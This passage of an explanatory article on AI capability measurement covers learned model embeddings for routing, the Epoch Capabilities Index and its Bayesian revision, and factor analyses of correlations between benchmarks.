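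*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of 21 routers on five datasets, including EmbedLLM's, with each router's settings tuned. The table gives routing accuracy in percent on EmbedLLM's data, as measured by three groups. Patel and colleagues' figures are for routers trained on 1,024 items, and the others are for routers trained on the full training sets.

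| Router | Chen and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedLLM | 60.2 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| IrtNet | 67.4 | 63.4 | not tested |
| LOCUS | not tested | 64.7 | not tested |
| Avengers-Pro | 62.1 | not tested | 66.7 |
| kNN | not tested | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| k-means clusters | not tested | 66.2 | 66.7 |

EmbedLLM's accuracy varies by more than six points between research groups, a gap about as large as IrtNet's lead over EmbedLLM. In the comparisons by Patel's and Lu's groups, the best simple method, which learns no vectors for AI models, does at least as well as any method that learns them.

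Two other successors leave the AI models' vectors fixed and train only the part that handles the items. *LLM DNA* (2025) computes vectors from the text of AI models' answers without training, and reports better routing than EmbedLLM. *ABLE* (2026) reaches 67.6%, slightly better than its own run of EmbedLLM. If vectors made without routing data work as well as those trained for routing, training them for routing can't contribute much.

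Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which AI models are strong overall. On a dataset they built with nine models, the routers chose almost the same mix of models for hard items as for all items, although correct answers to hard items were spread more evenly across the models. On EmbedLLM's data, they took each pair of models in which one got an item right and the other did not. Eleven trained routers gave the model that was right the higher score 67.6% to 68.6% of the time, and kNN did so 68.0% of the time.

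They also compare routers with an oracle that always picks a correct AI model if there is one. In their results, the average router scores about 31 points below the oracle on EmbedLLM's data. Much of this gap probably can't be closed, because most of the items are multiple-choice. When 112 AI models answer a four-option question, some will be right by luck even if all of them are guessing. Lu and colleagues checked for random variation by sampling each answer ten times, and the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. But they did this on the dataset with nine AI models, where lucky guesses matter far less.

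### New AI models

EmbedLLM learns one vector for each AI model in its training data, so a new model has no vector. One solution is to keep the item parameters fixed and fit only the new model's vector, using some of its answers. If the prediction formula is a dot product, this is ordinary logistic regression.

LOCUS needs only one pass through its network to compute a vector for a new AI model, and the model doesn't have to answer the same items as the others. For each item the model has answered, a small network combines the item's text embedding with the model's result. An attention network, the kind that language models use to relate words to each other, then condenses all these pairs into one vector of 128 numbers.

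Patel and colleagues tested this by leaving 16 of the 112 AI models out of training. About 128 answers were enough to place each of them, and including the 16 in training would have improved accuracy by less than a point. But the training data still contained close relatives of the omitted models, which made the test easier. For example, it included the 7B and 34B versions of CodeLlama when the 13B version was left out. The test also doesn't measure how well the method would place a current frontier model, because all 112 models date from 2024 or earlier.

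Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN*, ran a stricter test on 260 open AI models. They always held out each organization's AI models together, although related models from other organizations could remain. They retrained or recomputed eight earlier methods and used the vectors to predict properties of the held-out AI models. Their skill score is 0 for vectors of random numbers and about 1 for perfect predictions.

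JE-IRT, another method based on item response theory, had the highest skill (0.65) on 26 tasks of the usual kind, such as predicting benchmark scores, human ratings and the best AI model for a query. IrtNet scored 0.55, and a method that reduces each AI model's right and wrong answers to 32 numbers without using the items' text scored 0.44. JE-IRT's lead over this text-free method suggests that the text of the items helps.

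Ro and colleagues' own method, BULLPEN, adds the text of the AI models' answers. This helps with a different set of 20 tasks, such as predicting how long an AI model's answers are, how often it refuses and which family it belongs to. A version that uses only the answer text scored 0.48 on these tasks, against 0.35 for the best earlier method. Its score fell to about zero when they gave it another AI model's answers. A version that also uses the items' text and whether each answer was right scored 0.55 on the usual tasks, level with IrtNet and below JE-IRT. Answer text is therefore more useful for predicting an AI model's style and origin than its ability.

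### Unfamiliar benchmarks

Results on a benchmark that was absent from the training data are much harder to predict than results on new items from a benchmark that was included. Chen and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time and predicted every AI model's score on it from the text of its items. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Benchmark left out | EmbedLLM | IrtNet |
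|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 4 | 4 |
| MathQA | 9 | 9 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 11 | 11 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11 | 12 |
| GSM8K | 20 | 19 |
| MMLU | 25 | 19 |
| GPQA | 26 | 26 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 40 | 36 |
| All eight together | 21 | 19 |

An error of 36 points makes a predicted score almost useless. One likely cause is that nothing anchors β on the new benchmark. If the network misjudges the items' difficulty from their text, every AI model's predicted score shifts in the same direction. The order of the AI models could still be right, but this measure of error wouldn't show it. Actual scores on the benchmark from even a few AI models would reveal such a shift, and BenchPress always has some as input.

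### What the vectors record

An experiment by Patel and colleagues suggests that the vectors hold mostly benchmark-level information. For each AI model, they generated artificial results that matched its real accuracy on each of the ten benchmarks but assigned the right answers to random items, so the results contained no information about which items the model could answer. They passed these results through LOCUS and looked for the nearest real vectors. With 8,192 items, the model's own real vector was among the ten nearest, out of 112, about 97% of the time, although this is a lenient test.

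The vectors can also be short. LOCUS predicted right and wrong answers with 70.0% accuracy whether its vectors had 16 entries or 128.

### Why the axes have no fixed meaning

It is tempting to treat each entry of a vector as a separate ability, such as algebra or medicine. The data don't support this, because many different sets of vectors give exactly the same predictions. As with BenchPress, rotating all the vectors together changes nothing. Turn the vectors in the example by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (y, -x):

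| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, -2) |
| Model B | (1, 1.5) | (1.5, -1) |
| Algebra item | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, -1) |

A's dot product with the algebra item is 2.1 both before and after the rotation, and B's is 1.3. But A has the larger first entry before the rotation and B has the larger one afterwards, so a ranking by the first entry is arbitrary.

Rotation leaves the distances between AI models unchanged, but stretching doesn't. One can double the first entry of every AI model's vector and halve the first entry of every item's without changing any dot product, so two AI models that are close together in one solution may be far apart in another that fits equally well. One can also add a fixed vector c to every θ and α_q · c to every β_q without changing the predictions, so a vector of zeros doesn't mean zero ability. IrtNet can represent both changes exactly,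 because it computes α and β as linear functions of the same hidden layer. Adding a penalty on large vectors, as BenchPress does, rules out most such stretches and shifts but not rotations.

Even with the item side fixed, training may not produce a unique set of vectors for the AI models. Patel and colleagues trained EmbedLLM, froze everything except the AI models' vectors, and trained those again on the same data. The new vectors were far from the old ones, and predictions of right and wrong answers differed by up to 8.1%. The data probably constrain the vectors only weakly in some directions, so their positions along those directions depend on where training starts and stops. Rotation can't explain the difference, because rotating only the AI models' vectors would change the predictions.

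Once its network is trained, LOCUS always gives the same vector for the same answers. The distance between two AI models' vectors has a correlation of 0.89 with the share of items on which exactly one of them is right. Neither property makes any single entry in a vector a measure of ability.

### Turning a vector into one number

The safest way to get a single number for an AI model is **mean predicted accuracy**, which is the model's predicted chance of answering each item correctly, averaged over a fixed set of items. Chen and colleagues use this average to predict benchmark scores. Because the average depends only on the predictions, rotating or stretching the vectors can't affect it. It assumes that the predictions are accurate for the chosen items and that the set contains the right mix of items.

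In the example, A averages 67.4% and B 67.1% when there are equal numbers of algebra and medical items. A leads by 70.0% to 63.9% if there are twice as many algebra items, and B leads by 70.4% to 64.9% if there are twice as many medical items. The vectors don't determine which mixture represents general ability. EmbedLLM's test set is also lopsided, as the published percentages imply that 39% of its items come from MMLU.

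Mean accuracy also compresses differences near 0% and 100%. Averaging logits instead avoids this, and the average logit has a simple form:

average logit = (average α) · θ_m - average β

This measures how far an AI model's vector extends in the direction of the average item vector. The average rotates and stretches with the item vectors, so the result again depends only on the predictions. With equal numbers of the two items, A and B both score 0.75. Their mean accuracies differed slightly only because the sigmoid is curved.

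Another option is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the AI models' vectors vary most and scores each model by its position along it. This assumes that the models differ most in ability. In the example, however, the line from B to A runs in the direction (1, -1), so a position on it shows whether a model is better at algebra or at medicine. Doubling the first entries would also change the direction to (2, -1) without changing any prediction. Adding or removing models can change the direction too.

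BULLPEN's vectors show that this can go wrong with real data. In the version that combines all its sources of information, the second component follows ability most closely, with a correlation of -0.95 with mean accuracy. The first is more closely related to an AI model's architecture. The minus sign is arbitrary, so anyone who uses the second component as an ability score has to reverse its sign. The order of the components also means little here, because BULLPEN rescales its measurements to equal variance and each of the first ten components holds only 5% to 10% of the total variance.

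Regression can instead find the direction that best predicts a trusted outcome, such as human ratings. This direction has a clear meaning, but it measures ability only as well as the outcome does. The regression also needs ratings for enough AI models, and only 42 of the 260 models in Ro and colleagues' study had an LMArena rating.

A vector may not be necessary for this purpose. When Ro and colleagues predicted human and automated ratings of AI models' answers, plain accuracy on the test items had a skill of 0.71, while an IRT model with a single ability and JE-IRT's vectors each had a skill of 0.69.

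## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single ability score, which Epoch AI estimates from results on dozens of benchmarks. Benchmark difficulty is measured on the same scale, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Google DeepMind funded the work. Epoch AI updates the index as new scores appear.

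The formula is the IRT curve from the first section, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

expected score of AI model m on benchmark b = sigmoid(α_b × (C_m - D_b))

C_m is the AI model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. For a whole benchmark, the slope mostly reflects how much the items vary in difficulty. If the items are all about equally hard, the curve is steep because AI models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrow range of ability. A mixture of easy and very hard items gives a shallow curve.

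Ho and colleagues use whole-benchmark scores because many of the benchmarks they wanted to include have no item-by-item results. They know that ability isn't really one number, but they wanted to see whether the simplest approach, treating it as one, would give useful results.

### How one shared AI model links two tests

The three-model table from the first section shows how the method links tests that different AI models took. If both slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0, each score gives one new position on the scale.

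| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, 90% on the easy test | 0 + 2.20 | A = 2.20 |
| B, 95% on the easy test | 0 + 2.94 | B = 2.94 |
| B, 40% on the hard test | 2.94 + 0.41 | hard test = 3.35 |
| C, 60% on the hard test | 3.35 + 0.41 | C = 3.76 |

A is 1.15 below the hard test, so its predicted score there is sigmoid(-1.15), the same 24% as before.

All the estimates on the hard test's side of the table depend on B. If B had scored 96% on the easy test instead of 95%, the hard test would move up to 3.58 and C to 3.99, and A's predicted score on the hard test would fall to 20%. One percentage point matters this much because B is near the top of the easy test, where a small change in score produces a large change in the logit. In a real score matrix, many AI models link each pair of tests, so such errors partly cancel out.

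The example has four scores and four unknown positions, so the formula would fit perfectly whatever the scores were. The example therefore can't show whether the formula is right, and it leaves no data for estimating the slopes.

### Fitting 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. After two arbitrary choices, explained below, there are 253 unknowns to estimate, with about five scores for each. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest from outside sources whose set-ups vary. Ho and colleagues left out AI models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks to each other.

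The fit uses least squares with a small penalty on large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that the index used until November 2026, which is to minimize

sum over scores of (predicted - observed)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B - 2) × (sum of all α_b², D_b² and C_m²)

where M is the number of AI models and B the number of benchmarks. With 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, the factor in front of the penalty is only 0.0004. It matters mainly for an AI model that scores 100% on everything it takes. The sigmoid never quite reaches 100%, so without a penalty a higher ability would always fit such an AI model better.

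This formula measures errors in ordinary scores, whereas BenchPress measures them in logits. Near 0% or 100%, a large change in ability barely changes the predicted score, so results there have little influence on the estimate. Most of the information about an AI model comes from benchmarks on which it scores in the middle of the range.

### Two choices the data cannot make

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. The first section set B's ability at 0, which put A at -0.75 and C at 0.81. Setting the easy test's difficulty at 0 instead raised all three abilities by 2.94.

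The unit is arbitrary too. Doubling every slope and halving every ability and difficulty leaves each product α × (C - D) unchanged. Multiplying the slopes by a negative number, and dividing the abilities and difficulties by the same number, would fit just as well but reverse the scale, putting the weakest AI model at the top.

Ho and colleagues removed both ambiguities by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Changing the anchor benchmark made little difference to the results.

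ECI uses two AI models as anchors instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (ability - Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability) / (GPT-5's ability - Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability)

In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 has an ability of 2.51, which converts to an ECI of 146.7. Its published ECI in September 2026 was 147.1, so its score had barely changed despite a year of new data.

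### Reading the scale

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says that only comparisons between AI models are meaningful. A score of 0 doesn't mean zero ability, and a model scoring 150 isn't 15% better than one scoring 130. In theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

In data that Epoch AI published with an early version of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lower anchor, scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1% on FrontierMath, a much harder test. GPT-5, the upper anchor, scored 87% and 25% at its medium reasoning setting. The 20 ECI points between the two models covered most of the useful range of OTIS Mock AIME but only the beginning of FrontierMath's.

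The number of ECI points a model must gain to raise its score on a benchmark by a given amount depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests AI models on unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, which uses visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
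| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near its midpoint, the curve rises by a quarter of the slope for each ECI point, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. A score that is 10 percentage points too high because of chance or a favorable test set-up therefore overstates ability by about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is more precise, but it stops being useful sooner. An AI model with an ECI of 165 should score 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML.

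### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the actual ones on each benchmark. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variance (R²) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Across all the data, the mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical error is about 10 percentage points. BenchPress's 4.6 points is a median, so the two figures aren't comparable. Some errors follow a pattern by company. For example, Claude models do better on coding than predicted.

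An error of this size is tolerable for ranking AI models released years apart, but it makes ECI a poor substitute for running a particular benchmark. The other check, that the ranking agrees with users' impressions, is weaker because any sensible method would probably put GPT-5 above o3.

The S shape of the curve is an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well, with a mean squared error of 0.0095. The data therefore don't determine which curve is right, but the choice affects distances on the scale. Going from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but three times as much on the sigmoid. The claim that a 10-point gain on the index is equally impressive everywhere holds only if the sigmoid is right.

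Another worry is that developers tune their AI models to the benchmarks they advertise. To test this, Ho and colleagues estimated abilities separately from two groups of recent benchmarks: those that at least one leading developer had reported and those that none had. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 ECI points. Random splits of the same benchmarks often gave differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. But the test could easily miss a real effect, because each group had only nine or ten benchmarks. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

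### What goes into the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026, up from 39 and 147 in an early version. Epoch AI runs 13 itself, including FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. Another 32 come from external leaderboards. The remaining 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, with scores that developers reported. The older tests are needed to place models from 2023 on the scale, because those models score close to zero on most current benchmarks. Epoch AI leaves out models released before 2023 because the data are too sparse.

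Developers may report only their better results. Epoch AI publishes the results of its own tests whether good or bad, and so do the independent leaderboards. This reduces this selection bias but doesn't remove it.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that 0 is the score from random guessing and 1 is the highest achievable score. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a score of 70% becomes (70 - 25) / (100 - 25), or 60%. Correcting for faulty problems can change a score more. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1-3, so the highest achievable score is 57%. A reported score of 40% therefore counts as 70%.

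When an AI model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark. ECI is therefore an estimate of what a model can do at its best. Taking the highest score also slightly favors models that people have tested many times, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high.

### The change to a Bayesian version

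On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare AI models directly. Alexander Barry, a former statistician who leads Epoch AI's work on the index, had built a Bayesian version by that August.

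The original method was weak at estimating uncertainty. The error bars in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show how far an AI model's estimated ability can move before the total error of the fit rises by 5%. They measure sensitivity and don't have a particular probability of containing the true ability.

A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of each unknown before anyone looks at the data. It combines the prior with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed scores given those values, to produce a new distribution called the posterior. Epoch AI's software draws thousands of complete sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes from the posterior, so values that fit the scores well appear more often. An AI model's ECI is its average ability across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

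The draws also give the probability that one AI model is better than another. If it is ahead in 950 draws out of 1,000, that probability is 95%, provided the assumptions hold. Comparing the two models' separate intervals is less informative. In draws where a shared benchmark is harder, both models' abilities are higher, so their intervals may overlap widely even when one model is almost certainly ahead.

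Epoch AI first fits abilities, difficulties and slopes on a raw scale. The priors on abilities and difficulties are uniform from -50 to 50, a range so wide that in practice it barely constrains the fit. The difficulties must add up to 0, which fixes the scale's zero point, and the slopes must multiply to 1, which fixes the size of its units. Slopes are always positive, so a higher ability can never lower an expected score. The fit also estimates how much slopes typically vary between benchmarks, and a benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one. The method doesn't use an AI model's release date, developer or training compute.

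Epoch AI then converts every draw to the ECI scale with the formula for the two anchors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 come out at exactly 130 and 150 each time, so they have no interval, even though their abilities are no better known than those of other models. Every other interval describes a position relative to these two models and includes the uncertainty about their abilities.

**The likelihood.** The sigmoid gives an AI model's expected score, μ, on a benchmark. Actual scores scatter around it, and Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

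2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 - μ))

where σ_b is a noise level that the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. With a σ_b of 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 when it is 90%, and 2.8 when it is 98%.

Least squares gave an error of 10 points the same weight on every benchmark. The Bayesian version gives more influence to benchmarks whose scores stay close to the curve than to those whose scores are scattered. This is sensible if the scatter comes from small tests or inconsistent set-ups, but σ_b also includes real differences in skill. If some AI models are unusually good at chess relative to their general ability, the chess puzzles will look noisy and count for less.

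To be included in the index, an AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. The earlier rule required only four scores of any value, but four scores near 0% or 100% might not be enough to estimate a model's ability. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including the extreme ones.

### The trouble with perfect scores

A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

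The formula for the beta distribution shows why. Suppose an AI model gets a perfect score on a benchmark with a σ_b of 0.1, and its expected score is either 99% or 95%. If the perfect score is entered as 0.99, the two are about equally likely. If it is entered as 0.999, 99% is 9 times as likely as 95%, and if it is entered as 0.9999, 83 times as likely. Under least squares, the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 would hardly matter.

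No single cut-off is right for all benchmarks, because a perfect score is stronger evidence of high ability on a longer test. An AI model that gets 95% of items right would get full marks on a 20-item test about a third of the time, but almost never on a 500-item test. The problem is most serious at the top of the ranking, because the best AI models have the most scores near 100%. One remedy would be to account for the number of items in each benchmark.

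### Why new benchmarks look too hard

A benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate until an AI model scores near 50% on it. Suppose an AI model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on a new test. The logit of 2% is -3.89. If the test had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, its difficulty would be 150 + 3.89/0.21, or about 169. If it had WeirdML's slope of 0.08, its difficulty would be about 199. The same score is consistent with difficulties 30 points apart, and more scores of 1% or 2% from similar AI models would do little to narrow the range.

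Comparing a weaker AI model's score with a better one's gives an estimate of a benchmark's slope and difficulty. If a model with an ability of 150 scores 2% and one at 160 scores 20%, the logit of the score rises by 2.5 over 10 points of ability, so the slope is about 0.25 and the difficulty about 166.

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. They estimated that the hardest ones were far beyond any AI model available at the end of 2025, and part of that gap may come from the fit. The Bayesian version should be less prone to this error, because it pulls the slope of a benchmark with few informative scores towards the typical value and gives the difficulty a wide interval. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on how typical the new benchmark's slope is.

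### Current scores

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November 17, Epoch AI had given GPT-6.2 Astra roughly the same score as Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a list of Barry's publications, shows the top three models in mid-September, before the change of method, as GPT-6 Astra with 166, Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. GPT-6 Astra's later rise to 169 can't be attributed to the new method alone, since new results were also coming in.

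Scores had also changed before that. Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so an AI model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it. The table compares Epoch AI's early figures with those it published on September 1, 2026, both from the least-squares method.

| AI model | Early version | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |
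| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 |

The early version had separate entries for different reasoning settings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3, and the table gives the highest score for each. Taking the best score from any setting probably explains part of their rise. GPT-4's score hardly changed, but Kimi K2 gained almost 6 points, more than a quarter of the distance between the anchors. Comparing ECI scores from different dates can therefore be misleading.

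The September intervals were narrow near GPT-5 and wide far from the anchors. GPT-5.1's interval ran from 148.6 to 150.8, while the interval for LLaMA-7B, a small AI model from 2023, ran from 86 to 103. At the top, Claude Fable 5 (162.5), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6) were effectively tied, since each had an interval of about 6 points. Some intervals were strangely lopsided. Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so it could be anywhere from clearly worse than GPT-5 to clearly better.

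### Separate scores for math, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single fields. For the Math-ECI, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each AI model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. The SWE-ECI does the same for software engineering. Both use least squares, as the general index used to, and both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An AI model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field to get one of these scores.

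A model with a Math-ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, a Math-ECI of 170 and an SWE-ECI of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI but a higher SWE-ECI, at 167.

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI used a different procedure for its cybersecurity index, the Cyber ECI. It added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, fitted them together with the others by least squares, and estimated each AI model's ability from its cybersecurity results. Some AI models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but too few other scores for a general ECI.

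Comparing these versions can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics or at programming, because both are scaled so that the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is 20 points. Suppose that, in some common unit, the gain was really 2 units in mathematics and 1 in programming. A unit would then be worth 10 points in mathematics and 20 in programming. If a later AI model gained another unit in mathematics and half a unit in programming, both its scores would rise by 10 points, even though it had improved twice as much in mathematics.

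The general fit also hides such differences. If scores on mathematics benchmarks climb unusually fast as general ability rises, the fit gives those benchmarks steeper slopes and the estimated abilities don't change. Epoch AI says the field versions can still reveal a sudden jump, or one developer's AI models moving from below their general score to above it.

### Why a specialist can score low

The field versions are also useful because the general index penalizes specialists. For example, a coding specialist might take four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. It scores 82% on the one coding benchmark, which alone would imply an ability of 160, and 27% on each of the other three, which would imply 135. Because the benchmarks have identical curves, the least-squares estimate is about 141, the ability at which the predicted score equals the average score of 40.75%.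 This is far too low for coding and too high for the other areas. With three coding benchmarks and one of another kind, the same AI model would have received a much higher estimate.

DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, had an ECI of 95.6 in September 2026. Llama 2-7B, a general-purpose model about a fifth of its size and several months older, scored higher, at 98.4. The uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap almost completely, so the order may be wrong, but people choosing a programming assistant in 2023 would have clearly preferred DeepSeek Coder.

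## One general factor or several: what correlations between benchmarks show

A single number such as the ECI is a good summary only if AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively and proposed a single general ability, g, to explain why. Since 2023, researchers applying his methods to AI models have found between one and eight factors.

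### Factors and components

A factor is a latent ability that a statistical model infers from the correlations between tests. With one factor, and every benchmark standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula is

score of AI model m on benchmark b = L_b × f_m + error

Here f_m is the AI model's level on the factor and L_b is the benchmark's loading. The errors on different benchmarks are unrelated, so any correlation between two benchmarks comes from the factor and equals the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. With several factors, the formula has one such term for each.

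Principal component analysis, which the section on learned vectors described, divides up all the variance, including errors that affect only one test. Factor analysis divides up only what the tests share, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable. Percentages also depend on the number of tests. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component explains this share of the variance:

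(1 + (K - 1) × r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance with four tests and 54% with twelve. Even with four unrelated tests it would explain 25%, and chance raises that figure in a small sample. Parallel analysis allows for this by generating random tables of the same size as the real one. It keeps a component only if it explains more variance than the matching component in most of the random tables, usually 95%.

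### Three factors, then one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 AI models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors together explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers named them comprehension (33%), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Comprehension included summarizing news articles, reasoning included mathematics problems, and language modeling meant predicting the next piece of a text. The three factors fit the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, while researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from such a small sample, and a Bayesian version of the analysis grouped the tasks in nearly the same way.

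In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed the scores of 591 open language models on 12 tests. The final version of the study uses data from March 2024. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor explained 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people, where the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

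The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that statistical model failed. A single factor also fitted badly. Their final version has a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and it allows for three pairs of tests to correlate for other reasons. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could lie behind them too.

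Much of the remaining difference comes from which AI models and tests each study used. Some of HELM's models in early 2023 had only learned to predict text, while others had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Instruction tuning correlated at -0.50 with the language modeling factor and at 0.44 with the reasoning factor, so it made the two factors more distinct. Two versions of InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, also account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the published reasoning scores. They scored 3.6 and 3.1, and no other model scored above 1.04.

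Ilić and Gignac included no next-word prediction tests, so they couldn't have found a language modeling factor. Nine of their 12 tests consist of MMLU questions. Three of those nine, on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so including all three is close to counting one test three times. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

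The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in the scores of 60 AI models on 44 benchmarks, partly because they used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component that explains more variance than an average test does. Random data also produce such components. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used parallel analysis, which is stricter, and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks.

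### How the sample changes a correlation

The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on which AI models are included. In an invented example, one small model scores 20% on a mathematics test and 30% on a reading test, and another scores 30% and 20%. One large model scores 70% on mathematics and 80% on reading, and another scores 80% and 70%. The correlation between the two tests is 0.92 across all four models, but -1 among models of the same size, because whichever is better at mathematics is worse at reading.

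*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, correlate at about 0.50 across all 4,576 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard but at -0.64 within a selected group of 188. The paper attributes the reversal to the models' size.

Sha and Zhao also propose a quick way to estimate how many separate things a set of tests measures. They take each component's share of the variance, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total. The result is 4 for four equal components and 1 for a single component. For the leaderboard's six benchmarks, it is 1.7. Two of the six, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, so an average of all six counts nearly the same ranking twice.

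A single shared factor can produce a value near 1.7, so the 1.7 here does not imply about two abilities. Six tests that share exactly one factor and all correlate with one another at 0.7 would have one component with 75% of the variance and five with 5% each, which gives a value of 1.74. Sha and Zhao present the measure as a way to screen for redundant tests, not as a count of abilities.

### Epoch AI's correlations

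Epoch AI measured the correlations between about 15 benchmarks in its own data, sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It used only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five AI models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Benchmarks in the same category therefore tend to rank models only slightly more alike than benchmarks in different categories.

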